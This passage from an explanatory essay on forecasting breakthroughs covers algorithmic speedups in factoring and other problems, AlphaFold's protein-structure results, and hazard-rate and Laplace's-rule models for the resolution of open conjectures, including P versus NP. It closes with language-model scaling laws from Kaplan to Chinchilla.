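These methods exploit the structure of small-characteristic fields, and they have not carried over to factoring or to the prime fields that many real systems use. The team that factored RSA-240 in 2019 also computed a discrete logarithm in a prime field of the same size, 795 bits, and found it about three times as hard as factoring, when researchers had commonly believed the ratio was at least ten. This lowered the estimated difficulty, but by far less than the new methods did in small characteristic.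 Two problems can have similar running-time formulas for decades and still differ greatly in how much a new idea could speed up their solution.

### How often algorithms jump

Factoring and discrete logarithms are famous cases, so they are poor evidence of how often a forecaster should expect a jump. Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson tried to measure this in 2021 by tracing the best known algorithms for 113 problems. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found barely any improvement for about half of the problems and dramatic improvement for 14 percent. For between 30 and 43 percent, the algorithms had improved at least as fast as Moore's law.

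The problems in the half that barely improved may have had little room to improve. Li and colleagues cite a later study that found around half of the problems in its dataset already had algorithms with the best possible growth rate. A program that has to read n numbers, for example, needs at least n steps. A forecaster can sometimes rule out a large jump by checking whether such a limit applies, but no one has proved a useful limit for factoring.

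The comparison with Moore's law also depends on the size of the problem and spreads sudden gains over many years. Suppose the first algorithm for a problem takes n³ steps, and 40 years later someone finds one that takes n². For an input of a million items, the new algorithm is a million times faster. That averages 41 percent a year, or a doubling every two years, even though all the progress came in a single jump at the end. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from an average annual rate whether an extrapolation would have worked.

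Katja Grace's 2013 report for MIRI is more encouraging. She studied six domains: game playing (chess and Go), factoring, physics simulation, machine learning, operations research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling) and Boolean satisfiability (the search for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula). *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes her conclusion that algorithms had contributed about 50 to 100 percent as much to progress as hardware. The improvements were mostly incremental and formed fairly smooth curves over several years.

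Grace warned that her figures were probably optimistic, because people notice problems that are improving quickly, and problems with good measures of progress may improve faster than others. For chess and Go, she estimated the effect of faster hardware and attributed the rest of the gain to software, so an error in the hardware estimate also changes the software estimate.

The clearest evidence of steady progress comes from mixed integer programming, a branch of operations research in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. Hernandez and Brown extended Grace's analysis with results from Robert Bixby, who ran successive versions of commercial software on 1,892 problems with the hardware held fixed. The software's speed doubled about every 13 months for 21 years, a total gain of roughly 700,000-fold, while hardware improved about 1,500-fold. Bixby ran one of the companies that sold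 the software, so he had a reason to show large gains. Averaging over so many problems also hides jumps on individual ones. But users care about the average, and a forecaster could have extrapolated it successfully for two decades.

Sherry and Thompson's results are compatible with Grace's because they measured different things. Sherry and Thompson measured how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, and mostly ignored constant factors. By this measure the number field sieve has hardly improved since the early 1990s, because the formula for its number of steps is the same. Better polynomials and faster sieving each cut the computation it needs in practice by a factor of about ten, and Grace's measure of practical performance includes such refinements. Refinements within one method are common and much easier to extrapolate than large changes in the formula, which are rare and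 sudden.

Accepting a slightly worse answer can produce another kind of jump. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of stops. An exact solution for 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes, and it guarantees a trip at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

Li and colleagues looked for gains of this kind across 118 problems and found that only about a fifth had benefited significantly. Of the problems with no known exact polynomial-time algorithm, between a quarter and a third had an approximate one that ran in polynomial time. In each decade since the 1970s, new approximation algorithms brought improvements on about 8 to 12 percent of the problems, or around 1 percent a year. Nearly all of their speedups were either negligible or enormous.

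These surveys suggest that a large jump is unlikely in any one year, but likely enough over several decades that a forecaster should not ignore it. The surveys are not independent, since Thompson is an author of both. They also cover standard computer science problems that many capable people have long studied, and newer problems may have more easy gains left.

### Refinement after a polynomial-time method

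A problem's first polynomial-time method may not make later progress more predictable. Ladha and colleagues argue that once a problem has such a method, "methods are refined far easier than they are discovered". They present this as an observation about research, not a theorem. They give two examples besides linear programming.

Maximum matching, for example, is the problem of pairing up as many connected points in a network as possible without using any point twice. Before 1965 the only known procedure was to try every set of connections. Jack Edmonds then found a method that takes about V²E steps, where V is the number of points and E the number of connections. Others reduced this to VE in 1976 and √V·E in 1980. For a network with 1,000 points and 10,000 connections, the number of steps fell from 10 billion to 10 million and then to about 300,000. Nobody has improved on the 1980 formula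 in the four decades since.

The other case is factoring polynomials, which is a different problem from factoring whole numbers. A method from 1982 took about n^8 steps, too many for practical use. The exponent fell to 6 within two years and is now about 3.

These cases support a weak version of the claim. High exponents usually come down, and Ladha and colleagues know of almost no problem whose best method still has one. But they chose three successes, which do not show that a forecaster could have predicted the dates of the improvements. Matching algorithms improved for 15 years and then stopped improving. The number field sieve also shows that an algorithm can be easy to refine without running in polynomial time.

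A major theoretical advance can have no effect on a forecast. In November 2026 Google published a paper by its AI system Cogentic that claims a better guaranteed running time for factoring. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) explains that the best previous guarantee, from 1992, had a power of 1/2, the same as the quadratic sieve. The number field sieve does better in practice, but its formula rests on unproved assumptions. The new guarantee has a power of 1/3, but its constant is 105, compared with 1.923 for the number field sieve. Ignoring lower-order terms, it beats the 1992 guarantee only for numbers with more than about 18 trillion digits.

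The same month, rumours spread that an AI company had found a polynomial-time method for factoring. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentioned the rumours in a comment on his blog, which he later struck out, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published such a method. Even a genuine polynomial-time method might at first be too slow to use. One that takes n^10 steps, where n is the number's length in bits, would need about 41 million years to factor a 2,048-bit number at 10^18 steps a second, according to ilSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?*. If the claim about refinement holds, such a method would still be a reason to bring the forecast date forward, although nobody could say by how many years.

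### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Researchers have long tried to predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids. One approach is to simulate the physics with a program that calculates the forces between the atoms, moves each atom slightly, and repeats. Each step covers about two femtoseconds (2 × 10^−15 seconds), so simulating a millisecond takes about 500 billion steps.

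This method improved steadily with computing power. In 1998 Yong Duan and Peter Kollman simulated a small protein for one microsecond. In 2010 the company D. E. Shaw Research, using a machine it had built for the purpose, simulated another for a millisecond, a thousand times as long. The next year it reported simulations that had folded 12 small proteins into roughly the right shapes. At the same rate, simulating a full second would have become possible in about 2022. Many proteins take that long to fold or are much larger than the ones simulated, and small errors in the calculated forces would remain a problem. A reasonable forecast from this trend would have put routine prediction of ordinary proteins' shapes well after 2022.

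Since 1994, a contest called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested predictions of protein shapes every two years. Teams receive the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet published. The usual score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of the percentages of amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is about the width of an atom. The organisers considered a score of around 90 comparable to an experimental result.

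For the hardest proteins, those with no similar known structure, the best team's median score stayed around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. In 2018 DeepMind's AlphaFold scored a little under 60 and produced accurate structures for 24 of the 43 hardest targets, compared with 14 for the next best team. In 2020 a redesigned version, AlphaFold 2, scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 across all proteins.

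AlphaFold predicted protein shapes without simulating folding. The 2018 version used a neural network to estimate the distances between pairs of amino acids, then searched for a shape that fitted those distances. AlphaFold 2 learned to produce the shape directly. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had collected over decades, using the equivalent of roughly 100 to 200 GPUs for a few weeks. A forecaster who looked only at compute could easily have overlooked the growing collection of data that made this possible.

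Nobody seems to have made a dated forecast as explicit as Brent's before either result. The scores up to 2016 showed little upward trend, so extrapolating from them would have given only a very distant date. After the 2018 contest, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi judged that AlphaFold had made about two contests' worth of progress in one. Extending a line through the 2016 and 2018 scores would have given a little under 80 for 2020 and 90 in about 2021, which is close to what happened. But two points are very weak evidence of a trend, and the difficulty of the proteins varied from contest to contest.

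Someone following the contest closely would have had more warning than someone extrapolating simulation times. By 2016 the leading teams no longer relied mainly on physical simulation. They assembled fragments of known structures and looked for pairs of amino acids that tended to change together across related proteins, a sign that the two touch in the folded shape. AlphaFold built on this work. Simulation is still useful because AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape but not the path it takes to get there.

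## Estimating the date of a breakthrough when no method is known

When no method makes measurable progress on a problem, a forecaster has no performance curve to extend. The forecaster can still use how long people have already tried, and how long similar problems have lasted, to estimate the *hazard rate*, which is the chance per year that someone solves the problem, given that nobody has solved it yet. This gives a range of possible dates, usually a very wide one.

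### A constant hazard rate

In the simplest model the hazard rate, h, never changes. A problem then stays open for t years with probability

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

If the chance that someone solves the problem, called the hazard, is a constant h per year, the average wait is 1/h years. The half-life, the time within which the problem has an even chance of being solved, is about 0.69/h years. A hazard of 1 percent a year gives an average wait of 100 years, a half-life of 69 years and about a 10 percent chance that someone solves the problem within ten years.

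This model is memoryless, so a problem that has been open for 300 years has the same chance of being solved in the next decade as one posed last week.

Even a forecaster who knew the exact chance of a solution each year could not give a useful date. If that chance is a constant 1 percent, there is a 50 percent chance that the solution comes between 29 and 138 years from now, and a 90 percent chance that it comes between 5 and about 300 years from now. By comparison, ten-year forecasts of transistor costs were typically off by about two years.

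### Laplace's rule

In practice nobody knows the hazard. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed what is now called the rule of succession, which estimates it from the record of failures alone. The rule treats each year as a trial that succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability p, and initially assumes that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, so each failed year shifts belief towards low values of p. After n failures, the probability density of p is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, where the factor n + 1 makes the total equal one. The chance that the next m years also fail is the average of (1 − p)^m over this density:

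∫ (n + 1)(1 − p)^(n+m) dp = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1), integrating from 0 to 1

The chance of success within m years is therefore m / (1 + n + m).

The rule's weakness is clearest at n = 0, where it gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and 91 percent in the first ten. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* applies it to the Gherkin, a London tower finished in 2003. The rule would have given the new building an even chance of collapsing within a year. It leaves out what people know before the first trial, which is that towers rarely collapse and hard research problems are rarely solved in a year.

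Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, puts it back in. In the version he prefers, the starting density is k(1 − p)^(k−1), which favours low values of p when k is large. The same calculation then gives

chance of success within m more years = m / (k + n + m)

Setting k to 1 gives Laplace's rule. The chance of success in the first year is 1/(k + 1), so a k of 299 means a chance of 1 in 300. Raising k by one has the same effect on the forecast as one more year of failure, so k can be read as the forecaster's initial pessimism, measured in years.

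Suppose researchers have worked on a problem for 60 years without success, and two forecasters estimate the chance of a solution in the next ten. The optimist, who gave the first year a 1 in 2 chance (k = 1), now estimates 10/71, or 14 percent. The pessimist, who gave the first year a 1 in 300 chance (k = 299), estimates 10/369, or 2.7 percent. Both have seen the same failures, so the fivefold difference comes entirely from what they believed before the work began. After 60 failures, the optimist's estimate for the next year alone has fallen to 1 in 62, while the pessimist's has fallen only to 1 in 360.

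### What the formula implies about precision

The median further wait is k + n years, the value of m at which the formula gives one half. In the example, that is 61 years for the optimist and 359 for the pessimist. With k = 1, a problem that has been open for about a century is more likely than not to stay open for another.

The mean wait is infinite. To find an average wait, one adds up the chances that the problem is still open after 0 years, 1 year, 2 years and so on:

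(k + n)/(k + n) + (k + n)/(k + n + 1) + (k + n)/(k + n + 2) + …

The terms shrink roughly like 1/m, too slowly for the sum to converge. Once the horizon is long, each doubling of it adds 0.69 × (k + n) years to the average. The average keeps growing because there is a small probability that p is almost zero, which no finite number of failures can rule out. A forecaster using this model should therefore quote a median or the chance of success by a given year, not an expected date.

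The middle half of the distribution runs from (k + n)/3 to 3(k + n) years, which is 20 to 183 years for the optimist and 120 to 1,077 for the pessimist. The middle 90 percent runs from (k + n)/19 to 19(k + n) years, so its upper end is 361 times its lower end. Further waiting increases both ends in proportion, so this ratio stays the same.

### Choosing the unit, the start date and k

Laplace's rule gives different answers depending on how the forecaster divides up time. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in a region for ten years and want to estimate the probability of another ten years without one. The first treats the decade as a single trial and gets 2/3, while the second treats each year as a trial and gets 11/21, or about 52 percent.

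The two seismologists disagree because Laplace's rule sets k to the length of one trial, which is ten years for the first and one year for the second. Sevilla and Erdil recommend a version equivalent to setting k = 0, which makes the chance of another quiet decade one half, whatever unit of time is used. They warn that this version gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait, as there usually is with hard open problems.

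A better remedy is to choose k by judging how likely success should have been in the first H years. If that chance is q, then k = H(1 − q)/q. A 10 percent chance in the first 20 years gives a k of 180 years, and counting in months instead of years then makes almost no difference to the forecast.

Davidson applied the formula to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. He used only the inputs to research and the fact that nobody had succeeded by the end of 2020. The table gives some of his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

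| Chance in the first year | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 | Start in 5000 BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

The start date strongly affects an optimist's estimate, but it has little effect on a pessimist's unless it is thousands of years ago. Davidson considers the last column misleading, because a year in the Bronze Age brought far less technological progress than a recent one. When he weighted earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years.

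A trial can also be an amount of effort. Davidson's central estimate was 4 percent with calendar years as trials, 8 percent when he counted growth in total researcher-years and 15 percent when he counted growth in the compute used to develop AI systems. Effort and compute were both growing quickly, so he expected the years up to 2036 to add many trials relative to the number so far. His overall estimate was 8 percent, and other choices he found plausible gave estimates from 1 to 18 percent.

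The hardest choice is k, and Davidson acknowledges that his evidence for it is thin. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields reached, with a median time of 75 years, but none that they failed to reach. He also excludes any evidence about how close researchers are or how fast they are getting closer. This suits a problem where nobody can measure progress, but it leaves out the best information available when researchers can.

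### How long mathematical conjectures have stayed open

Mathematical conjectures offer the best data for choosing a hazard rate, because most have a recorded start and a definite end. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes a list of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates when mathematicians proposed and resolved them. The research group AI Impacts compiled the list in 2014 and updated it in 2020.

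Many of the conjectures were still open, and leaving them out would have made the waits look too short. The group therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool from medical research. If 50 conjectures reached age 40 unsolved and mathematicians resolved one of them at that age, the estimator multiplies the share still unsolved by 49/50. A conjecture that is now 30 years old and still open counts as unsolved up to age 30, then leaves the calculation.

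An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted the result closely. This corresponds to a constant hazard of about 0.6 percent a year.

Bergal warns that the sample contains only conjectures that people remember. They may forget old unsolved conjectures, which would make the estimated half-life too short. But some conjectures are famous because they resisted proof for so long, which would make the estimate too long. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

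Hisano and Sornette (2012) had earlier reached a similar figure in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, using 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which mathematicians had resolved 60 by January 2012. The simplest model that fitted gave each still-open conjecture a constant 1 percent chance of being resolved each year, which implies a half-life of 69 years, compared with Bergal's 117. Both studies drew on Wikipedia and probably share many conjectures, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent samples would be. Hisano and Sornette also tried three more complicated distributions but could not tell them apart from the simple one. They concluded that there was too little data, and that mathematics had changed too much over the centuries, for a meaningful answer.

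They started from a 2010 New Scientist article by Arbesman and Courtland. Arbesman and Courtland had used 18 solved problems to estimate a roughly 50 percent chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can solve in polynomial time every problem whose answers it can check in polynomial time.

A forecast based only on solved problems is biased towards early dates. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures had grown by about 2 percent a year, so most conjectures are young, and a young conjecture can be among the solved ones only if someone solved it quickly. If each open conjecture has a 1 percent chance of being solved each year and the number of new conjectures grows by 2 percent a year, the average wait among solved conjectures is 1/(0.01 + 0.02), or about 33 years, while the true average is 100 years.

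Hisano and Sornette estimated a 41 percent chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024, which looks too high on their own model. With a constant hazard of 1 percent a year, 41 percent is the chance that a problem posed in 1971, when Stephen Cook stated P versus NP precisely, is solved within 53 years. But by 2012 the problem had already been open for 41 of those years, and the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 was about 11 percent. Allowing for growth in the number of mathematicians, which Hisano and Sornette say they included, would add only a percentage point or two. The problem was not solved by 2024.

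In a later study, *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 61 conjectures that mathematicians had proved since 1960 and found no significant trend over time in how long each had taken. They took this as a sign that mathematical knowledge advances at a steady pace. The sample again leaves out unsolved conjectures, and the average age of conjectures when they are solved is hard to interpret. If mathematicians became twice as productive, they would solve many old conjectures, and the average might rise at first.

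### Does the hazard fall as a problem ages?

Laplace's rule and the constant-hazard model make different forecasts for old problems, even though both assume that a given problem's true hazard never changes. Under Laplace's rule, the forecaster's estimate of the hazard falls with each failed year, because each failure is evidence that the problem is hard. Similarly, in a large group of conjectures that differ in difficulty, the share of remaining conjectures solved each year should fall, because the easy ones are solved first and the rest are harder on average.

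The table shows the chance that conjectures of different ages will be solved in the next ten years. The last column uses k = 169, which makes the first-year chance 1 in 170. Davidson took that value from the AI Impacts data.

| Age of conjecture | Constant 1% a year | Constant half-life of 117 years | Laplace's rule (k = 1) | k = 169 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 6% | 48% | 5% |
| 50 years | 10% | 6% | 16% | 4% |
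| 100 years | 10% | 6% | 9% | 4% |
| 300 years | 10% | 6% | 3% | 2% |

If either study is roughly right, Laplace's rule greatly overestimates the chance that a young conjecture will be solved soon. With a realistic k, the choice between a constant and a falling hazard affects the forecast for the next decade much less, at least for conjectures up to about a century old.

Davidson's full framework covers the cases in between by adding a setting, v, for how sure the forecaster is about the problem's difficulty before starting. If the first-year chance is 1/N, the estimated chance after n years of failure is 1/(N + n/v). For example, if the first-year chance is 1 in 100, a century of failure lowers the estimate to 1 in 1,100 when v is 0.1, to 1 in 200 when v is 1, and only to 1 in 110 when v is 10. A very large v gives a constant hazard. A forecaster should choose a high v when the problem closely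 resembles others whose difficulty is well known, and a low one when it might turn out to be either trivial or hopeless.

The AI Impacts curve shows little sign of a falling hazard, but one would be easy to miss. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years and a falling-hazard curve with k = 117 both leave half the conjectures open at 117 years. At 234 years, the exponential curve leaves 25 percent open and the falling-hazard curve leaves 33 percent, but few conjectures are old enough to show the difference.

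Conjectures that stay open for a very long time favour a falling hazard over a constant one. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton 2019, written with Ken Regan) mentions the honeycomb conjecture, which holds that hexagons are the most economical way to divide a surface into equal areas. A written record of it dates from 36 BCE, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. At a constant hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance of a conjecture staying open that long is less than one in 700 million. With a falling hazard and k = 169, it is about 8 percent. However, hardly anyone worked on the conjecture for most of those two thousand years, so counting every calendar year as a trial exaggerates the evidence.

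Lipton and Regan also compared the constant hazard with the *Doomsday argument*, which assumes that a person comes across a problem at a random moment in the time it stays unsolved. The problem then has a 50 percent chance of remaining unsolved for another one-third to three times its present age, the same range as the formula above gives when k is zero. For P versus NP, which they dated to a 1956 letter by Kurt Gödel, this gave a 50 percent chance of a solution between 2040 and 2208. Lipton had heard of the problem within months of Cook's statement in 1971. If he had treated that as a random moment, he would have been almost certain of a solution long before 2019. The argument fails for people who follow a field closely, because they hear of its problems when they are new.

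A planned test should distinguish between the models better than any of these arguments. Sempere (2023), in *Measure is unceasing*, compiled 206 open conjectures and used Laplace's rule to predict how many of them mathematicians would resolve. His 90 percent ranges were 6 to 16 within three years, 11 to 24 within five and 23 to 40 within ten. He intended to check the count at each date and to trust the rule less if the count fell outside a 99 percent range.

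The constant-hazard models predict fewer solutions over ten years than Sempere's range. A hazard of 1 percent gives about 20, and the AI Impacts half-life gives about 12. However, AI systems have begun to solve open problems. Scientific American reports that language models found original proofs for at least two of the questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A surge of such proofs would raise Sempere's count for a reason that none of the models includes.

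### What experts expected for P versus NP

A specialist might know something about a particular problem that can't be learned from the average conjecture. William Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has asked theorists three times when they think someone will settle P versus NP. His report on the latest poll, in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, lists the results of all three side by side. The middle column below shows his counts totaled by decade.

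| Poll published | Respondents | Expected an answer before 2050 | Expected an answer before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 100 | 45% | 62% |
| 2012 | 152 | 28% | 53% |
| 2019 | 124 | 48% | 66% |

The answers changed a good deal for no obvious reason. Gasarch was amazed at the rise after 2012, because he knew of little or no progress on the problem since then. The poll's format may explain part of the rise. In 2019 he used an online form for the first time, and he suspected that people felt obliged to pick one of the options. Nobody said they didn't know that year, compared with 21 people in 2002.

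Individual answers varied much more than the averages. In 2019, 26 people chose the 2020s, 11 chose the years 4000 to 4100 and 11 said never. Hal Gabow expected a solution by 2029 because so many clever people were working on it. William Hoza thought nobody would ever settle the question. Lance Fortnow answered, "It's a Poisson distribution so I'll always say 50 years in the future," which in effect applies a constant hazard.

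In the first poll, in 2002, 17 of the 100 respondents expected an answer by the end of 2019, and all 17 were wrong. But the respondents as a group were no more optimistic than the record of other conjectures would justify, since a constant 1 percent chance per year gives a chance of about 17 percent over the same period.

The 2019 respondents were more hopeful about the long run. Two thirds expected an answer by 2100, while a 1 percent hazard gives 56 percent and the AI Impacts half-life gives 38 percent. These comparisons are rough, because the share of people who choose a date can differ from the probability that any of them would assign to it. Still, the experts' forecast seems close to what an outsider could have estimated from a list of old conjectures.

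Some theorists doubt that anyone can forecast when P vs. NP will be resolved. In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson agreed with the physicist David Deutsch that nobody can make even decent probabilistic predictions of an event that depends on new knowledge. Peter Shor chose the 2050s but said that nobody can see more than 30 years ahead, so he meant only that he didn't expect an answer before then. In *Our Thoughts on P=NP* (2020), Regan argued that the problem was getting too old for data on other conjectures to have any predictive value.

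Aaronson's objection applies most to a single problem. Forecasters can estimate a hazard rate, meaning how often proofs arrive, without foreseeing what the proofs contain, and they can check it on a large group of problems. Insurers similarly estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. If Sempere's count falls inside a range that someone stated in advance, that will be evidence against the strongest form of Deutsch's claim. It will be only weak evidence about P versus NP, which may be much harder than the typical conjecture.

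### Why stories of surprise are poor evidence

Discussions of unpredictable breakthroughs often rely on stories about experts who were badly wrong. In the best-known story, the physicist Ernest Rutherford gave a speech in September 1933 dismissing the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and, by his own account, soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others.

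Rutherford's forecast was better than it looks in the usual version of the story, which suggests that events refuted it almost at once. Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 but knew of no element that would sustain one. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the key evidence that uranium atoms split, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in December 1942. Rutherford was right that the methods he knew used far more energy than they released, but he wrongly treated the lack of a method as evidence that there would never be one. Piet Hut made a milder version of this mistake in 1997, when he said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go.

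Such stories are a biased sample because people retell the predictions that failed dramatically. Suppose 1,000 experts each say that nobody will solve the main open problem in their field within ten years, and each problem has a 1 percent chance of being solved in any year it remains open. About 96 of the experts will be wrong, and about 10 will be wrong within the first year. People would retell those 10 predictions as embarrassing failures, even though experts who put the chance of a solution in the first year at 1 percent would have been perfectly calibrated.

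People don't retell the forecasts of the roughly 900 experts who turned out to be right. They also forget most optimists who were wrong, because while a problem stays open there is no memorable occasion to quote them. David Hilbert reportedly said that his audience would probably live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and people remember the remark mainly because he was famous. Measuring how often experts are surprised would require every forecast made at a given time, as in Gasarch's polls, and not only those that someone later found worth repeating.

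### Signs that a breakthrough is coming

A researcher in the field may see signs that a breakthrough is coming, although waiting-time models treat it as arriving without warning. Partial results can show that only one step remains. Many people may start working on the problem at once, or several may make the same discovery independently, which suggests that the necessary tools have become available.

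In principle, partial results could make forecasts much better. Suppose a proof needs three steps in a fixed order, and researchers complete at most one step a year, with a 3 percent chance each year of completing the next one. The average total wait is 100 years. Before anyone has completed a step, the chance of a full proof within ten years is 0.3 percent. Once two steps are complete, it is 26 percent. A forecaster who can see the steps therefore does much better than one who assumes a constant 1 percent chance each year.

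It is hard to know how many steps a breakthrough will require. Davidson tested models in which AGI requires several achievements in sequence. In these models, the chance of success per trial started very low, rose to a peak and then slowly declined. After a few decades, their results were within a factor of two of those from his simpler models, because a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain must allow for the possibility that only one remains.

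Fermat's Last Theorem is a good test of whether anyone can estimate the date of a breakthrough when no method is known. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat claimed it in about 1637. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, a class of equations that mathematicians were studying for other reasons. Andrew Wiles then spent seven years proving enough of that conjecture to imply the theorem. He announced a proof in 1993 and, with Richard Taylor, repaired a gap in it in 1994.

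Ribet's result should have changed the forecast. Before it, Laplace's rule with 349 years of failure gave a 2.2 percent chance of a proof in the eight years from 1986 to 1994. After it, a forecaster could have applied the rule to the conjecture about elliptic curves, which dated from about 1955. With 31 years of failure, the chance was 20 percent. With k = 169, the increase is smaller, from 1.5 to 3.8 percent. In both cases the chance rose, but a proof by 1994 was still unlikely.

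Other signs were misleading or absent. By about 1850 Ernst Kummer had proved the theorem for a large class of exponents, including most of those below 100, but the full proof came more than 140 years later. In 1988 newspapers reported a proof by Yoichi Miyaoka that turned out to be flawed. Forecasters could not have seen effort rising either, because Wiles told almost nobody what he was doing. As Physics World notes, he also had to develop numerous new tools, and in 1986 nobody could have known that they would work. Ribet's result is easy to identify as the partial result that mattered only in hindsight.

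Effort is easier to observe when a whole field grows, but that growth may have little effect on any single problem. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures grew at about the same rate as the world's population, which they used as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. If that stand-in is accurate, the number of mathematicians per conjecture has stayed roughly constant, which may be why neither their study nor that of Kang and colleagues found clear evidence of proofs arriving faster. When a problem attracts a growing share of a field's attention, however, a forecaster has good reason to count researcher-years instead of calendar years.

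Simultaneous discovery is the weakest of these signs for forecasting, because it becomes visible only after the breakthrough has happened. János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky independently developed non-Euclidean geometry in the 1820s, after mathematicians had tried for some two thousand years to prove that Euclid's parallel postulate followed from his other assumptions. The coincidence suggests that the idea was within reach by then and that someone else would have found it soon if neither man had.

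## Language models: what scaling laws predict and what they miss

A language model's average error in predicting text falls steadily as developers use more compute to train it. Researchers can forecast that error for a large model from much smaller ones. They have found it much harder to forecast which tasks the large model will be able to do.

### Forecasting prediction error

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Its *loss* on each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next. A probability of 50 percent gives a loss of 0.69, and 10 percent gives 2.30. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text that was not in the model's training data.

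Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how this average changes with training compute, the amount of text and the number of *parameters*, the numerical weights that training adjusts. Their largest models had 1.5 billion parameters. With plenty of text and a well-chosen model size for each budget, the loss followed a power law:

L = (C0 / C)^0.050

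Here C is the training compute and C0 is a fitted constant. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The law held over eight orders of magnitude.

The loss cannot keep falling to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody could always guess the next word of a novel. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore used a formula with an irreducible term, E, for the loss that even a perfect model would have:

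L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406, α = 0.34, B = 411 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

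Researchers forecast a large training run by fitting a formula like this one to small models, then entering the large model's planned size and amount of training text.

### How the second law corrected the first

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the compute C is about 6·N·D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. A developer can use the same compute to train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues recommended making N grow as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. With 100 times the compute, a developer would then train a model 29 times as large on 3.5 times as much text.

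*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this advice to favour parameters over text seems to contradict the 2020 fits, in which the loss fell faster with extra text than with extra parameters. The two are compatible because, if text is the more effective input, a small increase in text reduces the loss as much as a large increase in model size, so the best balance needs less extra text.

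Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and used three methods to estimate the best balance between model size and training text for a given amount of compute. By all three estimates, size and text should grow at about the same rate, so with 100 times the compute, the model should be about 10 times as large and train on about 10 times as much text. By this rule, the largest models of the time had far too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on.

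The team tested the rule by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. Chinchilla also did better on a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher.

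Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the earlier mistake partly on the training schedule. Training usually ends with smaller and smaller adjustments, which lower the loss. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every run and read off the loss partway through, before this final improvement, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

Porian and colleagues found other causes in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They first reproduced the exponent of 0.88 for model size that Kaplan's team had obtained before adjusting it to 0.73. Counting the compute in the model's last layer lowered it to 0.70. Correcting the warm-up, an initial period of small adjustments that had lasted too long for small models, lowered it to 0.60. Tuning the remaining training settings lowered it to 0.52. They reached that figure without shrinking the adjustments at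 the end of training, so the schedule was probably not the main cause.

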